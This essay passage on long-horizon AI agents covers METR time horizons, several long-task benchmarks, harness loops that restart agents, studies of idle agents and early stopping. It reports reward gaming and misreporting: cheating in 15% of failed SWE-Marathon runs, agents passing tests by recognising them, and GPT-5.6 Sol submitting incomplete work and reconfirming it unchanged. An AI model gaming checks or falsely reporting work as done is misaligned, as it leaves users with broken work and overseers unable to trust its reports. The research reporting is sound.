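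For example, in February 2026 METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind Carlini's compiler, at about 14.5 hours. In March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made all the curves too shallow, and the estimate fell to 11 hours 59 minutes. The model's 80% horizon is far shorter, at about 70 minutes in METR's published figures.

The model's odds of success are four to one in favour on a 70-minute task and even on a 12-hour task, which is roughly ten times as long. Making a task ten times longer therefore divides the odds by about four, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. A 40-hour task, or a full working week, is 3.3 times as long as a 12-hour one. Since 3.3 to the power of 0.6 is about 2, the odds halve to two to one against, a 33% chance of success. The uncorrected February figures, 14.5 hours and 63 minutes, would have given 37%.

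Neither percentage is very reliable, because METR's suite had no task longer than 30 hours and the curve beyond that point is extrapolation. The human times are also noisy. METR calculates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. One way of correcting for this noise lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 38 minutes and raises its 80% horizon to 76 minutes. With those horizons, its chance of completing a 40-hour task drops to 22%.

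Models occasionally fail trivial tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and raises the 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the model runs from about 5 to 66 hours. At the top of that range, the model would complete most week-long tasks. METR's David Rein warned on Twitter that the figure was "extremely noisy", according to the newsletter Understanding AI.

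### What a horizon says about working alone

A 12-hour horizon describes how hard a task the model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than a person would. The model's chance of success also varies among 12-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours, always passed about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest. The kind of task clearly matters as well as its length.

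The human in the comparison is also a newcomer. METR's tasks are self-contained, so a two-hour task is one a new employee or contractor could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. Horizons differ greatly outside software. METR (2026), a note on the method's limitations by one of its main authors, reports that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, and that one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

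The note also considers how much autonomy a three-year horizon would imply. A model with that horizon might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job with no manager. The note's author says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks with back-and-forth between an agent and a human. Whether AI can engineer on its own depends mostly on which of these cases holds.

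Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. Several of his points come from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring leaves little room for value judgments, the agent never has to deal with other agents, and very few tasks penalize a mistake. He adds that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

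These are good reasons not to read a horizon as a forecast about jobs. They matter less for comparisons between models, because the models are tested on the same tasks and the differences are huge. METR puts the 50% horizon of the original GPT-4, from March 2023, at three and a half minutes. Opus 4.6 came out just under three years later with a horizon about 200 times as long, a gap too large to be explained by errors of a factor of two or three in the human times.

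### Why METR's tasks ran out

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model cannot do, and by 2026 it was running short of them. In January it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only five of those 31, so the lengths of the rest were estimates. By February, METR (2026) was describing the larger suite as nearly saturated.

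Opus 4.6 had come close to the limit of what the suite could measure. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author works at METR, the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In January the author had predicted that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, but a month later expected more than 100. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, only five of the 228 tasks were longer than 16 hours, and METR warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

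METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

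Two of the new tasks illustrate the gap. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first is the closest METR has come to testing open-ended engineering, since whoever designs an evaluation has to decide what is worth measuring. It is only one kind of task, and METR's staff, who design evaluations for a living, presumably have high standards. Even so, one might have expected models that do days of programming to produce at least one useful design.

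A long task may consist of many shorter ones. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Planned Obsolescence argues that most very long projects are partly like this. Two people can't usefully split the work of fixing one bug, since each step depends on the last. A month-long project can be split fairly well, and teams nearly always divide work that would take one person years. If so, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to keep a project of any size moving, with some managing the others.

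The author doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months. The projects in the previous section support both the argument and the doubt. Carlini had to divide up the Linux kernel for his agents, but the agents on the second Fermat proof divided their hardest theorem themselves. For very large projects, then, whether the agents can divide the work into separate parts is a better guide to difficulty than the hours one person would need.

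### Tests built for longer work

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours, well beyond METR's range. One task, similar to Carlini's project, is to write a C compiler in Rust that matches GCC on 896 tests. Another is to translate Kubernetes, a program that manages large groups of servers, into another programming language. A third is to build a working copy of the chat service Slack.

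For each task, the agent gets a prepared computer environment and written instructions that specify the outcome but not the method. Most tasks include some visible tests that the agent can run as it works. Stricter hidden tests determine the result, and for most of the copies of commercial products, another AI agent also tries out the finished interface. Each task has a human-written solution, which shows that it is possible. Agents had between two and ten hours per task, and nobody told them the limit.

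The researchers paired models with harnesses in 13 combinations and ran each combination five times on every task, for 1,300 runs in all. In the results, published in June 2026, no combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were recent at the time, but much stronger models have since replaced them.

The researchers had GPT-5.5 read the records of 526 failed runs on ten of the tasks and sort them by cause. In 42% of these runs the agent submitted code that didn't work, and in 31% it ran out of time. Another 15% involved cheating. The agent gave up or stopped too early in 8%, and in the remaining 4% the main fault was poor checking of its own work. Weak checking also contributed to nearly all the other failures, and better testing might have revealed the fault before submission in 524 of the 526 runs.

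Many agents also got stuck in loops, where they kept working without making progress. One made the same tool request 877 times in a row. In the Claude Code harness, the success rate fell from 42% for runs with little repetition of this kind to 3% for runs with the most. Attempts that processed more text did not succeed more often. When the researchers ranked the attempts at each task by the amount of text processed, the fifth with the least text succeeded 11% of the time and the fifth with the most succeeded 8% of the time.

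*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides each of its 46 tasks into parts and gives partial credit, because a simple pass or fail hides how far an agent got. The tasks range from repairing a robot's mapping software to checking collections of scientific images. In many of them, the agent has to find and fix faults that the researchers deliberately put into a project. An agent's score on a task is a weighted average of its scores on the parts, from 0 to 1, and at least 0.95 counts as a success. Most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs than the visible ones, so an agent can't do well by fixing only the examples it can see.

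In the version of October 2026, Grok 4.5 did best of 17 models. It succeeded at 13 of the 46 tasks, or 28%, and got a perfect score on nine. The average success rate was 6%. These numbers are low partly because the researchers adjusted the tasks until they were hard for DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the 17 models, and partly because they did not test any Claude model or any member of the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 families.

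Many failed runs earned partial credit. About 63% of all runs fell short of success but scored at least 0.05, and more than a quarter failed with a score of 0.5 or higher. Most unsuccessful runs (79%) ended because the 90-minute limit expired while the agent was still working. In another 19%, the agent stopped on its own. Some of these agents had nearly finished and apparently thought they were done. On one task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Others stopped much too soon. Kimi K2.6 averaged only 0.11 on the runs it ended early.

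Both benchmarks therefore measure speed as well as ability. Ninety minutes is a tight limit, and even ten hours is short next to the two weeks that Carlini's agents had. An agent that would have succeeded by the next morning counts as a failure. But most of these runs would not have succeeded with a little more time. Those that hit the 90-minute limit had average scores between 0.10 and 0.35, depending on the model, and the most expensive runs on *SWE-Marathon* did no better than the cheapest. A longer deadline would help agents that are making progress, but many of these agents were not.

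### Optimisers more than researchers

Much engineering consists of improving something that already works. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, studied this kind of work with 36 tasks from AI research and development. Seven involve developing AI models, 15 involve making computer systems perform better, ten are puzzles, and four involve speeding up code for graphics processors. In every task, the agent starts with a correct but deliberately poor solution, a stated objective and a program that scores each new version. It has two to 12 hours to raise the score. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on how the result compares with the starting version and with an expert's solution.

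Seven models attempted each task three times in June and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.74. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.24 when averaged over all three attempts, but 0.12 when based on each model's best attempt. So the weaker models could often find good solutions, but less reliably.

The researchers also scored three parts of the process separately. Writing working code was not usually what held the models back. All of them were good at execution, which means turning an idea into something that runs and gives correct results, with scores from 0.88 to 0.97. They varied more in how quickly they found a promising direction, scoring from 0.47 to 0.61, and in how well they kept their gains and recovered from setbacks.

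They concluded that current agents "operate more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers", partly because the agents produced few new ideas. The researchers took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be novel approaches. Most of the strong solutions adapted or combined established techniques. The count of three may be slightly low, because Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions first and people reviewed only those it had marked as possibly novel. The reviewers could reject solutions it had wrongly marked, but would not have seen novel ones it had missed. The scoring also didn't reward novelty, so an agent that raised its score with a well-known technique did what the task required.

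The phrase is also a milder criticism than it may sound. Human engineers combine established techniques most of the time, and making a program run faster is engineering whether or not the method is new. Although the result is evidence against agents being ready to act as independent scientists, it supports the idea that they can do a large part of an engineer's work once someone has set the objective.

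Two of the study's experiments show how much the agents' performance depended on what they had to work with. In the first, the researchers took a partly improved solution from the middle of a run and had the agent continue from it, once with its memory and notes and once with only the solution. Six of the seven models produced a better next step on average with memory, by between 0.04 and 0.15. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, did very slightly worse with it. Memory sometimes hurt performance by keeping an agent attached to an early, mistaken conclusion.

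In the second experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 revised the harness for a weaker model, LongCat-2.0. After every five saved versions, the new harness prompted the agent to consider whether its progress had stalled and, if so, to try a larger change. In response, the agent on one task stopped refining its Python code and switched to C, a faster language, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. The average score rose by 0.12 on the three tasks that Opus had used to develop the harness and by 0.06 on similar tasks. Scores on unrelated kinds of task did not clearly improve.

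The original agent's polishing of its Python could have looked like a lack of ambition, but a standing reminder in the harness was enough to change its behaviour, at least on that task. Zhong and Zhu have this kind of case in mind when they treat missing initiative as a gap in the harness. The reminder transferred poorly, though, so we shouldn't conclude that reminders can replace judgment in general.

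### What the tests supply

The four sets of tasks differ in length and subject, but in each of them the designers made the first decisions of the project.

| Test | Size of the tasks | What the agent starts with | What decides success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's suite, version 1.1 | From seconds to 30 hours for a person | Instructions with clear criteria for success | Automatic scoring | 12-hour horizon at 50% for Opus 4.6, as corrected in March 2026; unreliable for models above 16 hours |
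| *SWE-Marathon* | 40 to 400 hours for an expert | A required outcome, usually with some visible tests | Hidden tests, plus an AI agent for some interfaces | Under 30% of runs, June 2026 |
| *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* | Up to 90 minutes for the agent | A goal and the files it needs, often a broken project | Hidden tests with partial credit | 28% of tasks for Grok 4.5, October 2026 |
| *Beyond Final Scores* | 2 to 12 hours for the agent | An objective and a poor but correct solution | Automatic scoring throughout | Average score of 0.74 for Opus 4.7, July 2026 |

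Of the seven decisions in an engineering project, these tests cover designing, building, some of the checking and the decision to stop. The test designers chose the problem and defined what counts as success. The tests leave out maintenance because they end when the agent submits its work. A solution that no one could later modify therefore scores the same as a clean one if both pass.

Supplying a verifier probably makes agents look more capable than they are in ordinary work. AI companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest to use where a program can recognise success. Such tasks are also easy to turn into benchmarks. In its note on limitations, METR says that to avoid overestimating real performance, it would have to build its own suite from more realistic tasks than the companies use for training, which is hard. METR has also found that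 agents' results drop substantially when it judges the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, tried six current models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which rank first and second on its index of AI capabilities. The tasks came from one employer and may not resemble engineering. But the result fits METR's finding in November that models that excel at checkable work do less well where success is a matter of judgment.

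Every run in these four tests begins with an instruction that gives the agent its goal. The repair of Oxide's processor also had a known goal, so the results can help show whether agents could do that sort of work, though none of the tests includes a faulty circuit board. The results don't show whether an agent would have started a computer company, because a model that never did anything unasked could still get full marks on all four. Low marks aren't evidence that an agent lacks initiative either, since most of the agents that failed *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* were still working on their goal when the time ran out.

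## Drive: starting work without being asked

Benchmarks don't show whether an agent would start or resume work without an outside prompt, which is a question of drive, separate from desire and willpower. Suppose an engineer means to replace a failing pump. Desire is her preference for a working pump, and it explains why she works on the pump and not the lights. Drive gets her to start on Monday and return to the job on Tuesday. Willpower keeps her from wrapping the leak in tape and going home. People can have one of these without the others. Someone may want for twenty years to write a novel and never open a notebook, while someone else takes up a new hobby every month and drops it by the next. Drive and willpower are harder to tell apart when work resumes after a break. Roughly, a system lacks drive if it stops because its turn is over and has no way to start again, and it lacks willpower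 if it stops because the job has become hard.

### Why a chat model stops and waits

A chat model stays idle for two separate reasons. The first is that developers train it on conversations in which the assistant answers and the user speaks next, so it learns to end its turn with a marker. The software stops generating text when the marker appears. Agents also end their turns. Carlini writes that an ordinary coding agent with a long problem may solve part of it, but will eventually stop to ask a question, give a status update or request clarification.

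Second, nothing runs between turns. The model is a large set of numbers in storage, and the conversation is saved text. The model isn't really even waiting. A person alone in a room eventually gets bored or hungry and gets up, but nothing happens inside a model until a program calls it.

The remedies differ too. Further training can change when a model ends its turn, because the model learned that behavior in training. Training cannot make a model start itself, but a few lines of ordinary code can call it at any time. ShiftMag's complaint that agents begin work only when a user prompts them is therefore true of a model without such code, however clever the model is.

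### Loops, goals, clocks and assistants

The crudest remedy is a loop in the shell, the program in which programmers type commands. The loop starts an agent with a prompt, waits for it to finish and starts another with the same prompt. The software engineer Geoffrey Huntley described the method in mid-2025. He named it after Ralph Wiggum, the naive, eager-to-help boy in *The Simpsons*, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *What is loop engineering* recounts. The method went viral at the end of that year, according to *A Brief History of Ralph* (Dex, 2026).

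Carlini built his C compiler with a loop of this kind. His prompt told each agent to break the problem into small pieces, track its work, decide what to do next and keep going until the result was perfect. Carlini notes that Claude had no choice but to keep going, because the loop was meant to run forever. It ended once, when an agent accidentally shut down the program running the loop, which also shut down the agent.

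By the spring of 2026, coding tools had the loop built in. PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026) reports that Codex gained a feature called Goals and that Claude Code gained a /goal command in May. The user states an objective and a condition for completion. After each turn, Claude Code checks whether the condition holds, and continues if it doesn't. Unlike the original loop, this one can finish, but *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities* points out that the user still has to supply the success criteria. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that Max Kanat-Alexander, an engineer, thinks the original loop may have been a temporary hack until harnesses could do the same from a single prompt.

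Silas Alberti runs research at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. One night he told Claude Fable 5 to keep working until he woke up, and eight hours later he found it still making real progress. Anthropic, which sells the model, published this story in a customer profile, *Working at the frontier* (2026), which presumably leaves out nights that went worse. Still, the story suggests that a plain request can now override the model's habit of ending its turn.

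In all these cases a person starts the work and software keeps it going. Scheduled and event-triggered runs can start with nobody present. Claude Code's /loop command repeats a job at a fixed interval, and PHP Architect describes teams that have an agent examine every automated test failure as soon as it happens. Devin can join a team's chat discussion without anyone calling on it, or investigate a spike in a live system. Alberti expects such sessions to make up 90% of agent sessions within a year or two.

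*GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts work when its user leaves. After 30 minutes without activity, the system sends the agent an automatic message that the user is away, but assigns no task. The agent chooses one from its built-in routines for inspecting the computer and improving its own tools, under a policy that forbids payments, publishing and destructive changes.

Proactive assistants bring the same idea to people who don't program. Anthropic introduced Claude Duet in October 2026 as a rival to OpenAI's dots and Meta's Muse. It sends a morning briefing drawn from the user's email, calendar and other apps. It then checks those apps every few hours and messages the user only when it judges that something needs attention. Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots* reports that Anthropic chose that interval because constant checking would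 use up a subscriber's allowance much faster. Users can set how often it messages them and about what.

Duet is now meant to notice an angry email from a customer, the sort of initiative that Daniel Dines said AI could not take. The Indian Express' *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic’s personal AI agent* explains that Duet would have to show the user its reply before sending it. Anthropic concedes that Duet can misjudge urgency, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*.

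| Remedy | What starts the work | Who chose the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Restart loop | The end of the previous session | The programmer who wrote the loop |
| Goal command | The user's command, then each check that finds the goal unmet | The user, with a check that the tool's makers built |
| Scheduled run | A clock | The user or team |
| Event-triggered run | A failed test, a chat message or an absent user | The team, or the agent's developers |
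| Proactive assistant | A check every few hours, then the model's judgment that something matters | The company, within limits that users can adjust |

People chose all of these triggers, but how much the triggers leave the model to decide varies a great deal. A restart loop runs whether or not there is anything worth doing, while Duet has to decide at each check whether to act.

### Agents with nothing to do

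A trigger can start an agent without giving it a task. Several researchers have studied what agents do in that situation, with very different results.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found that AI agents were mostly idle. The researchers gave ten models folders of invented but realistic public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing tables or a city's budget proposals. The folders contained problems that needed attention, including overdue reviews and gaps in the data. The instructions were as open as "Do what you want", and each agent had up to 50 turns.

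The agents read the records in 97% of the 1,800 open-ended runs. In 80%, they wrote nothing before their turns or time ran out, often reading the same files again and again. They produced a document or set themselves a task in only 19%. When told to write a short summary, they produced something in 86% of runs.

Some of the agents may have been idle because they couldn't ask what to do. In a third of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but the harness gave it no way to contact anyone, so a run that would have ended in a sensible question counted as doing nothing. This is a less likely explanation for the results of a follow-up test, in which the researchers told the agents to look at the files and see what needed doing. Nine of the models mentioned at least one of the planted problems in 59% of runs but worked on one in only 3% of them. They noticed the work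 but rarely started it, which is probably about as clear a sign of a lack of drive as an experiment can give.

The tenth model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved quite differently. It worked on a planted problem in 87% of its runs, although in 35% it also wrote a file that contradicted the records. It was probably the strongest model in the study, and most of the others were small or old, so the 80% figure is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

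Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, found that the agents stayed active. He ran six leading models of that year three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the harness immediately called the model again with its own last message as the new input. Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects, four into experiments on the model's own thinking, and seven into philosophy about its own nature. What the agents did depended heavily on the model. All six runs with OpenAI's models produced projects, while all three with Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. One run with OpenAI's o3 began with ant colonies and moved on to an algorithm in which ants also leave warning trails. The agent wrote a program to test the idea and, since it couldn't run code, found four bugs by reasoning through the program.

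The prompt had a part in this. It said that the models had no task, but also that they were "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose proactively what to explore. Claude Sonnet 4, which was tested in both studies, found something to pursue in all three of Szeider's runs but produced something in only 32% of its open-ended runs for Kozachek and Srivastava. The gap is only suggestive because the studies count different things, but the prompt's few sentences of encouragement may account for much of it.

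*TerraLingua* (2026) varies this encouragement by changing only the end of the prompt for agents that share a simulated world. The agents receive either no motivational text, a statement that they have no set goal and may choose their own, or encouragement to invent things. According to Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, the agents encouraged to invent produced more at first, but they neglected to gather resources and find their way around, and their society became less stable. Encouragement in a prompt can evidently increase activity without making it more useful.

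Agents that do start something may choose dull tasks. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had a small open model, Qwen3-4B, set its own tasks. It chose to write a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and several programs for recognising square numbers, all common exercises in its training data. It also repeated tasks when it had forgotten to record finishing them. The researchers' explanation is that nobody had trained the model to come up with tasks, and they see no reason why such training shouldn't work.

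Stronger models seem less repetitive. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) ran 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents for 30 hours, each alone on a simulated island. Every hour the harness restarted the session and restored the island, but kept the agent's notes and programs. The agents took up a variety of activities despite identical starting points. Each had a file describing its disposition, so these agents had some guidance too.

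The longest-running trial is the AI Village, run by the research group AI Digest. Since April 2025 it has given leading models their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. It usually gives them a goal but sometimes lets them choose their own. AI Digest records that on one "holiday" in May 2025 the agents wrote a 160-sentence science-fiction epic and began planning a party for 100 people. In October, one agent made generative art and another struggled with a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, according to AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025). By the third day the organiser was reminding them to stop waiting around.

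In February 2026 the organisers put the reminder into the opening message, which urged agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". AI Digest's *Pick your own goal* (2026) reports that the agents then built, among much else, a timeline of the Village's own history, which grew from 276 events to 487 in two days. One agent wrote 52 essays in a single day. (An AI model wrote these summaries, and its enthusiasm shows.)

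Some of the Village's agents stopped work too early, while others kept expanding their projects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes early, and the organisers eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents. In five minutes of discussion, other agents turned a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme with buried time capsules and environmental sensors. Kozobarich thinks the common cause is that agents lack a reliable sign of when a goal has been met. If so, some apparent failures of drive are failures to judge whether any work remains. In a review of the project's first nine months, the AI Village team reports that newer models stayed on task much better than older ones, but warns that the project shows only what can happen, because it runs one copy of each model and has no controls.

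### One sentence from a professor

A very open request falls between a specific task and no task at all. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School who writes about AI, tried several in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026). He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to create the most impressive thing he could share with readers when the model launched. It had to fit into a blog post, grab people quickly and show the model's range. Without any feedback from him, Fable made a video entirely with code, gave it a twist ending, and asked him not to reveal anything until readers had watched it to the end. He judged the video as good as a human expert's work under the same restriction.

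Mollick also told Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sales representatives about local governments' planned parks and water projects before the contracts went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Then it began setting up scheduled tasks to run the business, and asked whether it could send requests for public records. Mollick stopped it there and asked only for a demonstration, partly because he worried that it would take customers' money and give them poor value.

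The most relevant detail is that the model scheduled its own future tasks, because a business needs work every week. In every row of the table above, people chose what would start the agent. The model's authority to schedule tasks came from a single sentence by Mollick, and the experiment ended before anyone could see whether the business would have kept running. Still, a model with access to a scheduler now needs a person to prompt it only once.

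### People who begin almost nothing

Auto-activation deficit, also called loss of psychic self-activation, is a neurological condition that looks like a loss of drive and little else. It usually follows damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain. These deep structures help select and start actions. Patients may stay in the same place all day without speaking or taking any initiative. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* notes that outside stimulation can partly and temporarily reverse this.

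*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) describes LD, a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. After waking from a 15-day coma, he did not speak or start any activity unless someone prompted him. When asked how he felt, he described complete mental emptiness. His voice was faint, but he could speak louder for a while when asked.

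Fifteen months after the injury, LD still badly lacked drive. Yet he scored 99 on Raven's matrices, a demanding test of reasoning with visual patterns, where the average is 100. He did much worse when he had to produce his own material. On a test that asks for as many words as possible beginning with a given letter, he scored 3 against a norm of 16. Lasting damage to his planning, memory and mental control could explain that low score just as well as his lack of drive could.

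His recovery separates drive from ability more clearly. By three years, his score for loss of drive had improved by about 75%, and he was choosing films to watch and going shopping regularly. His planning and memory had hardly improved, and his score on the matrices was 92. Riveros and colleagues also cite a patient with damage to a lower part of the basal ganglia who lost initiative but kept normal mental control, and another with damage higher up who had the opposite problem. These are only a few patients, each with a slightly different injury, but together they are good evidence that drive and ability depend on partly separate circuits.

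The condition also helps to distinguish drive from desire. Levy and Dubois propose that the damaged circuits normally amplify a signal that helps to select thoughts and actions. *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* explains that without this amplification, a person can still respond emotionally to a situation, but the link between a reward and the behaviour that would obtain it is too weak to produce the behaviour. The novelist with the unopened notebook has a mild version of the same problem.

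This means we can't infer a lack of ability directly from a lack of drive. LD could do a hard task that he would never have started himself. Likewise, an agent that rereads its files for 50 turns when it has no task might be capable of the work, and the only way to find out is to give it the task. A brilliant result on request is also no evidence that an agent would have started by itself.

The comparison fails in several ways. LD was awake all along, with a working brain, a history and interests he had lost touch with. Between calls, a model has no process under way that could fail to turn into action. LD's silence also came from an injury, whereas a chat model hands the turn back because its developers trained it to. Stimulation helped such patients only partly and temporarily, so an engineer with the condition would need a colleague beside them all day. A shell loop can fill that role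 for an agent, at no cost beyond the computing.

### Whether a loop supplies drive

One could object that a loop only imitates drive, much as an alarm clock gets people out of bed without giving them ambition. Carlini's loop would have kept restarting his agents even if the compiler had already been perfect. In Levy and Dubois's account, the human signal strengthens some thoughts and actions over others, whereas the loop prompts the agent in the same way whatever it is considering. PHP Architect approvingly quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code: "I don't prompt Claude anymore. I have loops running that prompt Claude." A sceptic would reply that Cherny still does the prompting and has merely automated it. Nachkov and colleagues similarly concede that their own agent's implementation or system prompt always constrains the goals it generates, so they aim at most for an agent that appears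 to choose its own goals.

The opposing argument is that, under the definition of drive, it shouldn't matter whether nerve cells or a shell script starts the work. Zhong and Zhu would count the loop as part of the system that does the engineering, so its prompts would not come from outside. People didn't choose their own starting mechanism either. It evolved, and LD's case suggests it is partly separate from the circuits that reason and plan, much as the loop is separate from the model.

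The sceptic's best point is about selection. It applies well to the 2025 loop, less well to Duet, which must often decide that nothing deserves a message, and even less to Fable, which decided what its newsletter would need and when. The argument about who installed the trigger seems weaker to me than it first looks, because it would also rule out hunger as a drive. It may show that the drive isn't the agent's own, but that is a separate question about agency.

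Loops and goal commands plainly supply one half of the definition, the power to resume work, which long projects need most. The other half, starting work, is harder to supply. Agents now start small jobs unasked, such as investigating a failed test or drafting a reply, within limits that people have set. None of the agents described here started a large engineering project that nobody had pointed it towards. A company that wanted an agent to try could give Fable a timer, a budget and a request to build whatever seemed worthwhile. Fable would certainly start something, but it is harder to say whether anyone would want the result.

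## Willpower: persisting and refusing shortcuts

A loop can restart an agent that has stopped, but it cannot make the agent do the hard part of the job. An agent can spend all night polishing finished work, or get past a failing test by writing code that recognises the test. Resisting such temptations takes willpower, which Cantrill believes programs lack.

### Willpower in people

In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), the philosopher Richard Holton describes a resolution as an intention formed in advance to withstand desires a person expects to have later. The engineer with the failing pump resolves on Monday to replace it properly because she knows that by Thursday she will be tempted to tape it instead. Holton thinks temptation usually works by changing a person's judgment, so on Thursday she believes that tape would be fine just this once. In his view, willpower is largely refusing to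 reopen the question, and weakness of will is giving up a resolution too readily.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie tries to explain why the question comes up again at all. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he argues that people value a delayed reward roughly by the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is what the reward is worth when it arrives, D is the delay and k measures impatience. Suppose that going home early is worth 50 to the engineer, a working pump three days later is worth 100, and k is 1 per day. Ten days ahead, the early evening is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the pump 100/14, or 7.1, so she plans to do the job properly. When the moment comes, the evening is worth 50 and the pump only 100/4, or 25, and she reaches for the tape. If she discounted the future at a constant rate, her preference would never reverse. Ainslie's remedy is the personal rule. If she treats today's choice as a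 precedent for all the similar ones to come, she has to weigh a whole series of good pumps against a whole series of early evenings, and the pumps have a better chance.

In *An Opportunity Cost Model of Subjective Effort and Task Performance* (2013), Robert Kurzban and colleagues propose that mental work feels like an effort because the mind is estimating the value of what else it could be doing. Their model is an alternative to the popular theory that self-control uses up a limited fuel. On their account, studying is harder with a phone on the desk because the phone makes the alternative to studying more valuable. They see the feeling of effort as useful because it helps people judge when to move on.

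### What carries over to an agent

A model doesn't wear out with use, because it answers the thousandth request with the same stored numbers as the first, and only the text it receives has changed. It also gains no free time by finishing early, but it may still rush if its training rewarded answers that merely looked complete.

Persistence isn't always a virtue in an agent, any more than in a person who keeps putting money into a hopeless business. Computing time has other uses, but they matter to whoever is paying for it, and the model gets no feeling that tells it to move on. A harness can stop the run instead. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness did this as soon as the model predicted that the task was impossible, which saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs but lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) find in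 *Doomed from the Start* that agents often continue runs that are already bound to fail, and that a program reading the model's internal activity can detect many of these early.

Holton's account carries over best. An instruction can serve as a resolution, because it is given before the work starts, and keeping to it means not reconsidering it whenever something easier turns up. Someone else usually made the resolution, so an agent that keeps to it is more like a conscientious employee than a successful dieter. But willpower in the functional sense depends only on whether the agent keeps to the resolution, not on who made it. An agent can fail to do so by stopping early, substituting an easier task, or drifting away from the goal over a long run.

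### Stopping early

The most detailed evidence on early stopping comes from office work. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) generated 1,050 tasks in seven simulated businesses, including a factory and a logistics company. They measured a task's size by how much text a reference program exchanged with its tools to complete it, which ranged from about 64,000 to about a million tokens. Each agent could make more tool requests than the reference program had needed. As the tasks grew, the average share of goals the five models completed fell from 90% to 47%.

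Larger tasks are harder, which could explain the fall even if agents never quit early. But among failed runs in which the agent submitted a final answer, Liu and colleagues also counted those with less than a quarter of the goals complete and more than half of the tool requests unused. Their share rose from 2.4% on the smallest tasks to 54% on the largest. In one of the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete 81 pages of documents. It submitted its answer after finishing 11 pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted requests. When the harness prompted it, in neutral terms, to confirm, it submitted again without doing any more work.

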